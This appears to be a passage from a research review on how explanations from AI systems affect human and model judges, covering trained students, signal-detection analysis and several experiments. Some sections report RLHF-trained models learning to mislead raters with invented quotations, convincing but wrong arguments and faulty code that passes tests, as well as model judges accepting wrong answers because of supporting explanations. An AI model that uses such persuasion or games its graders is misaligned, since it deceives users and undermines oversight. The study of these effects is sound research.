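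Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was to predict what a model would say about a person's income, and the human figures came from the earlier study by Hase and Bansal. The second was to say whether a model's price for a piece of furniture would go up if the furniture were longer. The third was to detect whether a model had trained on faulty data, in which an average had replaced some people's ages. They recruited 80 people for each of the second and third tasks, 20 for each type of explanation. SHAP and GAM, like LIME, give each feature a score for its contribution, while Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction. The agents' figures below are for the largest amount of data tested.

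| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the model | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Longer furniture | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

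Where one explanation was far better for the agent, it was also better for people. LIME stood out for both in the furniture task, as did SHAP and GAM in the search for faulty data. Small differences between agents meant little. In the furniture task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP or GAM than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though the human differences were not significant. The agents were also 12 to 36 points more accurate than people. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only on large gaps between agents and not to treat the agent's accuracy as a forecast of people's.

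This is better evidence of a match with people than Pruthi and colleagues had, but the human studies also put people in a position much like the agent's. Participants practised on 15 cases with feedback before the test, and in the furniture task the researchers told them to ignore anything they knew about furniture prices. In pilot studies, the researchers had described a positive importance score as contributing to a high price, and several participants took this to mean that a longer item would cost more, which doesn't follow. The researchers then shortened the description so that people would learn from the feedback instead. That was sensible for their purpose, but outside an experiment people do interpret scores in such ways, and they rarely get feedback on 15 practice cases.

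The furniture and faulty-data tasks didn't involve accepting advice either. Participants answered a question about a model, and no AI proposed an answer. SimEvals could include such a proposal, since the agent can take in whatever a participant would see. But the agent learns from the correct answers, so it will learn to ignore an explanation that carries no information. The agent would show how much a reader could get out of an explanation, but it would lose any tendency to defer to one just because it is there. Chen and colleagues say that their agents leave out cognitive biases and should inform human studies, not replace them.

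### Trained students compared with model judges

A large language model can also use an explanation without any special training, by reading it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June 2026, Hong and Roth compared this approach with a trained student. They had three small language models answer 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair made up of two questions about the same passage. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, saw a small model's answer to the first question, with or without an explanation, and predicted the same model's answer to the second. Hong and Roth call GPT-5-mini a judge, though they didn't ask it whether the first answer was right.

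They then trained a student for each model and type of explanation, following Pruthi and colleagues. For two of the three models, the table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama: judge | Llama: student | Mistral: judge | Mistral: student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
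| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Sentence plus top word | 8.9 | −1.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Highlights rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

Reasoning written before the answer, known as chain-of-thought, helped both the judge and the students. The most influential sentence, inserted into a fixed template, was the second-best explanation for the judge but did not help the students. Hong and Roth's rank correlations between judge and student were highest for chain-of-thought and weak or negative for the templates, but these correlations are less informative than they seem. Each covers one type of explanation and rests on only six points, from three models and two closely related measures. It shows whether the judge and the student agree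 about which *model* gains most from that explanation. The gains in the table compare the explanations more directly. They support the same broad conclusion, that a researcher choosing between highlighted sentences and after-the-fact explanations would make a different choice depending on whether the judge or the students did the scoring.

The likely reason is that the student already sees the passage, so it gains little from learning which sentence mattered for an earlier question. The judge's prompt, as Hong and Roth print it, contains the two questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence gives the judge some of the missing text. Even a randomly chosen sentence improved the judge's predictions for Llama by 4.5 points.

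Much of the benefit of chain-of-thought seems to have a similar source. Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and of the other two models' answers by 16.3 and 20.1 points. Reasoning from the third model, Qwen, was slightly more useful for predicting Llama (22.8 points) than for predicting Qwen itself (22.3). An explanation can therefore score highly by helping the judge work out what any competent model would answer, even if it reveals little about the model that wrote it.

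*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness (2026)* addresses this problem by keeping only questions on which the judge and the model under study disagree about the correct answer. The judge then can't predict the model's answer by answering the question itself and has to infer it from the model's reasoning. Reasoning counts as actively helpful only if the judge predicts correctly with it and incorrectly without it. This makes the score a better measure of what an explanation reveals about a model.

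## Which harms a model student catches and which it misses

An explanation can harm readers by teaching them something false that they use in later decisions. Even an explanation that teaches nothing can lead readers to accept a wrong answer because it came with a reason. Suppose an AI identifies a building as Art Nouveau and adds that strict symmetry is typical of the style. Symmetry is really a mark of Georgian buildings, so a reader who believes the explanation may get the next building wrong. If the AI adds only that the design clearly reflects its period, the reader learns nothing about architecture but may be less inclined to question the answer.

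The claim about symmetry is false content, and the extra willingness to accept an answer is misplaced deference. False content can lower a trained student's score because the student has to apply what it learned to new examples. Misplaced deference can't lower the score, since the student is never asked to accept or reject an answer.

### Correct answers with false explanations

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied false content by pairing correct advice with incorrect explanations. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six photographs alone, then twelve in the main task, then six more alone. In the main task, one group had no AI, one saw an answer from GPT-4o, which was always correct, and two saw the same answer with an explanation. One of these two groups saw correct explanations,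 and the other saw explanations that justified the answer with features of the wrong styles. At the end, people described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

| Group (40 people each) | Main task | Alone afterwards | Descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer alone | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
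| Incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People shown incorrect explanations did significantly worse in the main task than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021), and their descriptions were worse than those of people who saw only the answer (p = 0.046). But when people worked alone afterwards, the nine-point gap between the incorrect-explanation and correct-explanation groups was not significant (p = 0.085).

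Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task, because accuracy dropped once the AI was gone. But accuracy dropped by about as much for people who had seen only the AI's answers, without explanations, and anyone who loses a source of correct answers should do worse. People with incorrect explanations improved by 11.2 points over their first six photographs, while the group without AI got slightly worse. Most likely, false explanations took away the benefit of true ones but left people no worse off than if they had seen no explanation.

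This study can't show over-reliance, since accepting the AI's answer was always the right choice. It may show some deference, as average trust was 48.8% with correct explanations, 47.1% with incorrect ones and 44.7% with the answer alone. Spitzer and colleagues take this to mean that explanations increase trust whether or not they are correct. But they report no statistical test of these small differences, and average trust was 46.3% in the group that had no AI.

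Researchers could run the same comparison on model students by training one on photographs, labels and correct explanations, and another on the same photographs and labels with incorrect explanations. Explanations that tie Georgian features to the label "Art Nouveau" should make a student worse at labelling new photographs, much as misleading marks lowered the score of Pruthi and colleagues' BERT student by almost nine points. A student can also label thousands of photographs, so the result would be far more precise than one from 40 people per group.

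However, the student's score falls only if the false content makes the AI harder to predict. In the architecture study the AI was always right, so predicting its answers meant identifying the styles correctly. When the AI is wrong, as ChatGPT was about the Go board, a false explanation can raise the score. To catch this kind of false content, researchers have to score the student against the truth instead of the AI's answers.

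### How more accepted errors can mean higher accuracy

Misplaced deference is hard to catch even with human readers, because it can improve their overall accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, a person ends up right by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. If the AI is right with probability p, the person's accuracy is

p × (acceptance of right) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance of wrong).

An explanation that changes the two acceptance rates therefore changes accuracy by

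p × Δ(acceptance of right) − (1 − p) × Δ(acceptance of wrong),

where Δ stands for the change in each rate.

In Kim and colleagues' general-knowledge experiment, explanations raised people's acceptance of the AI's right answers by 11.0 points and of its wrong answers by 4.6. If p is the share of questions the AI gets right, those changes improve people's accuracy whenever 11.0p is greater than 4.6(1 − p), which is when p is above about 0.29. Explanations would therefore raise accuracy even if the AI were wrong on two questions out of three. The gain is 3.2 points if the AI is right half the time and 9.4 points if it is right 90% of the time. In every case, people accept more of the AI's errors than they would without explanations.

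The figure of 0.29 is rough because each condition had only 308 judgments, which puts the 4.6-point rise about 1.4 standard errors from zero, and because people may respond differently to explanations from an AI that is usually right. The melanoma experiment by Xu and colleagues gives a higher threshold. Adding written explanations to the classifier's predictions raised acceptance by 4.8 points for right predictions and 6.5 for wrong ones, so accuracy would improve only if the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. It was right on ten of the twelve photographs, so the formula gives a gain of 2.9 points, which matches the measured gain in overall accuracy.

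The explanations in both experiments contained some information, but a pure trust cue, which leaves d′ unchanged, can also raise accuracy. A reader with a d′ of 1 and a criterion (c) of 0 accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. A cue that lowers c to −0.4 raises these rates to 82% and 46%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reader's accuracy rises from 69% to 79%, even though they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and accept more of the wrong ones.

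The cue could go much further before it stopped paying off. In signal detection theory, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′,

which is −2.2 for this reader when p is 0.9. At that point they would accept 99.7% of right answers and 95.5% of wrong ones, and their accuracy would be 90.1%. Accepting everything would give 90%. So if developers trained explanations on people's total accuracy with an AI this good, the training could push people towards accepting nearly everything. Replacing the model student with people isn't enough to prevent misplaced deference.

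*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, does not count following an accurate system on every decision as appropriate reliance, however well people perform. How often people follow the AI is also not enough to measure appropriate reliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be 100% if they overrule only its errors, or 33% if they overrule only its correct answers.

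Accepting an AI's answers more readily can sometimes be right, though. Someone who rejects 31% of the right answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time is too cautious, if wrongly rejecting an answer is as bad as wrongly accepting one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following an AI too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell situations apart. The cue reduces only the loss from following the AI too little.

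But total accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, even though one often does more harm than the other. For the reader with the 90%-accurate AI, the cue stops being worthwhile once accepting a wrong answer does about 7.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the wrong answer is that a melanoma is benign, the ratio could easily be higher.

### Two styles with the same score

A model student can rank explanation styles differently than people do. Suppose an AI marks expense claims as valid or invalid. In a plain style, it writes, "Invalid, because the date on the receipt is after the trip." In an assured style, it writes, "After a careful review of all the documents, this claim is clearly invalid, because the date on the receipt is after the trip."

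The extra words come with every decision, valid or invalid, right or wrong. They can't help a student predict which claims the AI will reject next, while the point about dates can, and both styles include it. Students trained on the two styles should therefore score about the same. Suppose each gains 6 points over a student without explanations, and suppose that people respond to the assured wording as the reader above responded to the cue:

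| | Plain style | Assured style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's gain | 6 points | 6 points |
| People accept right decisions | 69% | 82% |
| People accept wrong decisions | 31% | 46% |
| People's d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| People's c | 0 | −0.4 |

The student would miss some benefits too. If the AI added that the receipt is on page 3 of the claim, people could check the date faster and might catch more errors, but the page number wouldn't help the student with the next claim.

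Nobody seems to have tested such a pair on both students and people. The nearest human experiment, by Marusich and colleagues, gives only weak support to the assumption about assured wording, since persuasive explanations didn't make people follow the AI more often than neutral ones did. Persuasive wording may still have affected judgment. About 30% of people were more accurate than the AI when they saw only the prediction, and 31% with neutral explanations, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups, but these differences were not significant. People also took much longer to decide after reading the most persuasive explanations, which suggests they didn't simply accept them.

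### No reward for persuasion, or a reward for it

If developers trained explanations to raise a student's score, the assured style would earn nothing extra, but it wouldn't lose anything either. The result would be different if they trained explanations to win people's approval. Approval is the share of answers that people judge to be right:

p × (acceptance of right) + (1 − p) × (acceptance of wrong).

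A rise in accepted errors counts against the explanation in the formula for accuracy, but in its favour here. The table shows how many percentage points the cue that lowers c from 0 to −0.4 would add to or subtract from each possible reward.

| What training rewards | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained student's score | 0 | 0 |
| People's accuracy | +9.7 | −1.4 |
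| People's approval | +12.7 | +13.8 |

Persuasive writing can persist even though the student's score doesn't reward it, because a language model may already write in an assured style before this training starts and the score doesn't discourage that style. Training could even make the style more common by accident if, for example, longer explanations contain more information and also sound more authoritative. A length penalty, such as the small one Shu and colleagues use, would counter this by discouraging words that don't raise the score. This all applies only to trained students. A model that judges whether to accept an answer, like those Cai and colleagues tested with plain, persuasive and vacuous explanations, could reward persuasion through its approval, as a person does.

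The best-known experiment on approval is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training chatbots. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, fit a "reward model" that predicts those judgments, and then train the chatbot to get high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues did this with small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and one to general chatbot preferences. In the second, the model wrote a program and was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which stood in for the checks that people tend to run.

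They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could read the passage. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Errors in people's judgments | Wrong outputs approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
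| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' correctness barely changed. People became more willing to approve answers and also worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. With general preferences, the model was right on about half of the questions, so an error rate of 48.2% means that people approved right and wrong answers almost equally often. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones passed the tests that people wrote.

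Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone, which, like a student's score, does not depend on how convincing the argument is. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong outputs increased far less. The arguments about the passages were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward correct answers only by judging how the argument sounded.

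If people approve 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, a model that becomes 10 percentage points more accurate gains 3.8 points of approval. If they can't tell right answers from wrong ones, greater accuracy doesn't raise approval, and the model can earn a higher reward only by being more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with general preferences by supplying the full passages, using a newer model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check long documents either. This fairly describes some feedback, but the paper by Wen and colleagues presents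 the set-up as standard practice and doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the passage.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation in their repaired experiment, so a model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problems. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The 2024 results are therefore good evidence of what happens when a judge can't check the answer, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is in ordinary training.

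In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with literally true statements. These results measure what the model wrote, so they don't show how many wrong answers people accepted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can make a reward favour uncritical agreement with the user. Sycophancy differs from persuasion because the model shifts towards the view the user already holds, but both can earn approval for wrong answers.

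Rewarding a pleasant experience would have a similar problem. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who felt more connected to the AI, on a scale that included trust, tended to over-rely on it more (r = 0.22) and to be more accurate (r = 0.26). Both correlations would appear if these people accepted all of the AI's answers more readily and the AI was usually right. However, the correlations are weak and can't show whether the feeling of connection came first.

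Developers can reduce the benefit of persuasion by rewarding decisions on a balanced set of cases. If the AI is right half the time, the formula for the best criterion gives c = 0, so making people lean towards acceptance doesn't increase the reward unless they were too cautious to begin with. The experiment by Shu and colleagues used a similarly balanced set, with half of the texts written by people and half by an AI. The explanations gave hints without a verdict, so the relevant lean was towards calling a text human or AI-written. When a language model chose its preferred explanations for AI-written texts, it picked ones that hinted at a human author in over 83% of cases. People who read explanations from a model trained on those preferences recognised only 45.7% of the AI-written texts. With explanations from a model trained on predicted human decisions, they recognised 63.0%, and they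 did about as well on texts by people.

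## Whether language models are also swayed by explanations

Unlike a trained student, a language model that reads an answer and its explanation together could defer to the explanation. Developers already use such models to grade other models' work. Recent experiments suggest that most models accept an answer more readily when an explanation argues for it. Findings are less consistent on whether models also respond to an explanation with no relevant content.

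### The same answer with different explanations

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called JUPE in which only the explanation changes. Its main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen models from five families then judged each answer with access to the image but not the correct answer.

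The judges saw each answer alone and with several types of explanation. For the plain explanations, GPT-5.4 mini looked at the image and justified the answer. The chain-of-thought explanations were the reasoning it had written with its original answer. For the persuasive explanations, it rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement, while keeping the original evidence.

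There were also two controls. The vacuous text was a fixed paragraph about "considering all relevant factors" that could go with any image. The mismatched text was the reasoning for another question in the same domain, so a question about countries' GDP might come with an argument about disease in Tajikistan.

The table shows average acceptance rates across the 14 judges, and the average change in c and d′ compared with seeing the answer alone.

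| Explanation | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Change in c | Change in d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | | |
| Plain | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain-of-thought | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

With plain explanations, the judges rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%. They also rejected fewer right answers, so the main change was in their criterion, as in the experiments on people. The average change in d′ was close to zero, but the 95% interval for plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the results don't rule out a gain as large as the 0.17 in the general-knowledge experiment with people.

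Explanations changed even verdicts that had seemed certain. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time once a supporting explanation was attached, and switched to "definitely correct" in 23% of cases. Any change to the prompt would change some verdicts, but with the vacuous text the judge accepted the answer only 10% of the time and switched to "definitely correct" in only 7% of cases.

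Persuasive rewriting added nothing to the effect of a plain explanation. Three models, two of which were also among the 14 judges, rated how much rhetoric each technique produced. Their ratings did not correlate with how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. However, every technique averaged below 3 on a five-point scale, so JUPE provides little evidence about very heavy-handed persuasion. The rewriting also kept the original evidence, which may have been what convinced the judges.

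### Supporting text, empty text and irrelevant text

The vacuous paragraph made these judges slightly stricter, with a 95% interval for the change in c of +0.03 to +0.12, so text in the form of an explanation is not enough by itself to make them more accepting. The mismatched explanations made all 14 judges stricter, and the average rejection rate for right answers rose from 23.3% to 54.0%.

Those extra rejections were errors too, because an irrelevant argument doesn't affect whether an answer fits an image. A judge may infer from such an argument, as a person might, that the writer doesn't know the answer, but the researchers had added the text themselves, so it wasn't evidence of that.

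The judges therefore responded to text that supported the answer, not just to the presence of text. More support didn't have a larger effect, though. On an automated measure of how strongly a text implies the answer, plain explanations scored 0.70, chain-of-thought explanations 0.49, and both controls close to zero, but chain-of-thought explanations lowered c slightly more than plain ones did.

The vacuous text is an imperfect equivalent of the placebic explanations used with people. It contains neither the answer nor a claim that the answer is correct, and it ends with an unspecified conclusion drawn "with moderate confidence". It also mentions highlighted regions and annotations, which many images may not have. The placebic text in the nutrition app, by contrast, endorsed the recommendation. Cai and colleagues didn't test a closer equivalent, such as "The answer is Ethiopia because that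 is what the chart shows". Their result shows that these judges don't accept more answers whenever they see a paragraph of reasoning-like prose, but an empty endorsement might still increase acceptance.

### Differences between judges

The effect varied widely between judges. The eight judges with publicly available weights rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when the answers came with supporting explanations. The rejection rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often with explanations than without them.

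Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with every kind of supporting explanation, and by the same amount with the vacuous text, so the supporting content seems not to have affected its criterion. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its d′ rose by 0.50 with plain explanations and by 0.29 with the vacuous text, which contains no information about the answer. Each judge saw only 96 wrong answers, so these figures are rough. On separate questions about objects in photographs, Luna did accept more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

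Knowing the right answer only partly protects a model from accepting a wrong one. JUPE has another 70 questions that the judges could answer themselves 93% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini deliberately wrote wrong answers to these, and the judges rejected 84% of them without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. GPT-5.4 mini was also a judge, and although it could answer 98.5% of these questions, persuasive explanations lowered its rejection rate by about 7 points.

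Visual explanations can have a similar effect. In the photograph test, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain explanation. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer, the rate fell to 50.3%, even though the box shows only where the object is, not whether it is the right one.

Cai and colleagues tried adding a sentence to the judges' instructions. The most effective one told the judge to be conservative about accepting answers, and it increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to the rate with explanations and no added sentence. The next best told the judge to determine its own answer before checking the proposed one, and it increased rejection by 13%. This second instruction resembles asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, but most judges had little chance to follow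 it properly because they ran at the lowest available reasoning setting and were told to output only a verdict. In a separate test where judges reasoned before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers.

### Confidence in electricity forecasts

Lukassen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the mere presence of an explanation, even an empty one, makes language models more confident. Their evidence comes from five experiments in which two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made 2,730 judgments about a program's forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use.

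In the placebo experiment, the judge received a forecast, the data behind it and the program's usual error. The judge estimated which of four ranges the forecast's error fell in and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. In some conditions it also received an explanation written either for that forecast or for one from a different week.

| Explanation | Correct estimates | Confidence, both models | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
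| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
| For this week | 47.9% | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| For another week | 45.8% | 3.90 | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Accuracy hardly changed. Confidence was higher with the real explanation than with none (p = 0.002), but the increase came entirely from DeepSeek-R1. The most important comparison for testing whether the mere presence of an explanation affects confidence is between another week's explanation and none, and that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the real explanation and another week's either (p = 0.12), but that doesn't show they had the same effect. Another of the five experiments compared confidence with and without real explanations while keeping the judge's other information the same. Average confidence was 3.92 with explanations and 3.81 without, and the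 difference was not significant (p = 0.62).

The borrowed explanations also contained usable information, because the models that wrote them were told to state how much confidence a reader could place in the forecast. The sample that Lukassen and colleagues print describes the program as reasonably reliable, gives its usual error and states that the reader can reasonably trust the prediction. Most of this would be just as accurate for any other week, so a judge could respond to it without mistaking which week it described.

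The confidence ratings also don't measure how much the judge relied on the forecast. The judge rated its confidence in its own estimate of the forecast's error, so a judge that was sure the forecast was 30% off would report high confidence while rejecting it.

### Missed warnings

In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues did ask the judge to assess the forecasts themselves, calling each one reliable or unreliable. They took 60 real weeks and made a second version of each with false figures for the household's past consumption, abnormally low in the cold season and abnormally high in the warm one. The program then made new forecasts from these figures.

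Without explanations, the judges flagged 30% of the forecasts based on false data and accepted 95.0% of the genuine ones. With explanations, they flagged 15% and accepted 98.3%. By the usual formulas, these rates give a d′ of about 1.1 in both conditions, while c falls from −1.08 to −1.58. So the judges accepted forecasts more readily when they had explanations, but their ability to tell good from bad did not clearly change. The verdicts in JUPE follow the same pattern, although the two studies seem to disagree.

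Most of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55.0% of the altered cases without explanations and 29.2% with them. GPT-4o flagged only 5.0% without explanations and 0.8% with them, so its rate could not fall much.

This experiment had no borrowed explanations, so it can't separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of what the explanation says. The content could easily explain the result. The writers received the false data along with the program's accuracy on ordinary weeks, and they described the forecasts as if nothing was wrong. A judge that believed them would become more accepting even if it had no bias towards explanations in general.

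In another experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, the judge's position was closer to that of a trained student. It studied forecasts for five earlier weeks, with the actual error of each, and then estimated the error of a new week's forecast, which came without an explanation. Its confidence in the new estimate averaged 3.57 whether or not the five examples included explanations. The judge learned from examples in its prompt rather than through training, but the result fits the argument that a test without explanations can't detect a response to them. There was also no sign that reading explanations earlier makes a model more confident later.

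### Why the results on empty text differ

The results still differ on text with no relevant content, which made JUPE's judges slightly stricter and may have made the electricity judges slightly more confident. Both could be true, since a judge can become more confident in its own estimate without becoming more willing to accept someone else's answer.

The irrelevant explanations were also more obviously irrelevant in JUPE than in the electricity study. In JUPE, they described another image. In the electricity study, they described the same house, program and kinds of data, and differed mainly in the numbers. A model that checks only roughly whether a text fits the case would reject an argument about Tajikistan but might not notice that an explanation described the wrong week.

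The choice of models could also matter, since DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o responded differently in the same experiment and JUPE's 14 judges varied even more. We therefore can't generalize from two models to language models as a whole. The increase in confidence with borrowed explanations was small, 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and statistically uncertain. JUPE provides better evidence about acceptance because it tested more judges and measured verdicts directly, although it tested empty text with only one paragraph.

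Some models respond to cues with no relevant content. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare pairs of summaries that sometimes carried credible-looking but uninformative badges. They report that labels and badges shifted the models' explanations towards the cue, and that signs of confidence and extra length changed verdicts even when the summaries were identical. These results make it hard to argue that language models can respond only to relevant information, although a badge is not a placebic explanation because it doesn't offer a reason.

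Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect by making the judge write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, before it gave a preference. The judge couldn't edit the notes afterwards and had to base its scores on them. This gives it more opportunity to check the summaries than a one-line instruction does.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) tested both people and language models on everyday reasoning questions with several possible answers. Explanations in favour of an answer raised people's ratings of implausible wrong answers but lowered their ratings of correct answers that had seemed highly plausible. In JUPE, by contrast, judges accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. Part of this difference may come from the limits of the rating scale, as in the experiment with news headlines. Both people's and models' initial ratings strongly influenced their later ones, especially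 for wrong answers.

### When a judge misses a problem it can detect

A model reader can also approve a bad explanation because of the question it has to answer. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of why a request had been refused. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the US had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. A language model gave only the excess assets as the reason. This was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would still be refused because of the home.

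Twenty language models wrote explanations for refusals under seven sets of rules, covering areas such as food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. Because the rules were exact, Arunkumar V could compute whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the decision. Language models made three other judgments. Each model rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were correct and whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named.

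The table shows how well each rating separated explanations that could reverse the decision from those that couldn't. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen explanation that works above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Judge | Rated the reasons 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, "Are the reasons correct?" | AUROC, "Would acting on them work?" |
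| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The high ratings for correctness may be justified, since 74% to 97% of the explanations, depending on the model that wrote them, gave a reason that really had led to the refusal. A judge can therefore be right about the reasons and still give a high rating to an explanation that leaves the person without a remedy. But the correctness ratings barely distinguished explanations that gave such a reason from those that didn't (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56), so the judges may also have been lenient.

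Two of the judges could detect the problem when asked what would happen next. The third did much worse, so the right question only helps if the judge can work out the answer. The question also affected other ratings. When GPT-6 Luna rated the overall quality of 700 explanations without first considering whether they would work, its ratings separated working explanations from the others less well (AUROC of 0.89 instead of 0.94).

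Arunkumar V also had six smaller models act as applicants. They read about 120 refusals that each had several independent causes and chose which facts to change. When the explanation named only one cause, 73% of their choices dealt with that cause alone. Depending on the model, they addressed every cause in 1% to 4% of trials, compared with 11% to 96% when the explanation named them all. The models were following the explanation, which gave no sign of any other cause. A true but incomplete explanation can therefore mislead a model even if the model has no tendency to defer.

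### Similar behaviour with different causes

When people accept answers more often because they come with reasons, they may do so partly out of courtesy or because they feel they understand. The same behaviour in a language model doesn't show that it has either motive. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) considers this problem for the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge a statement as truer if one has seen it before. The standard explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. A language model might have a similar internal signal, or it might use the earlier text through a mechanism unrelated to ease of processing, or reproduce a pattern in human writing.

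At least one explanation of JUPE's results involves no social response. The supporting texts described what was supposedly in the image, and the judges could answer only 52% of the main questions correctly on their own. A judge that can't read a chart well has some reason to use a description of it as evidence. Its mistake is to trust a description written to defend an answer, right or wrong. This would also explain why vacuous text, which makes no specific claim, didn't increase acceptance.

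If the judges were weighing the explanations as evidence, a warning about how the writer had produced them should make the judges discount them. Cai and colleagues came close to testing this by telling judges that the explanation might bias them or be persuasive. Neither warning was among the two instructions that worked best, but both were mild. A better test would be to tell the judges outright that the writer would have defended a wrong answer just as readily, which Cai and colleagues didn't do.

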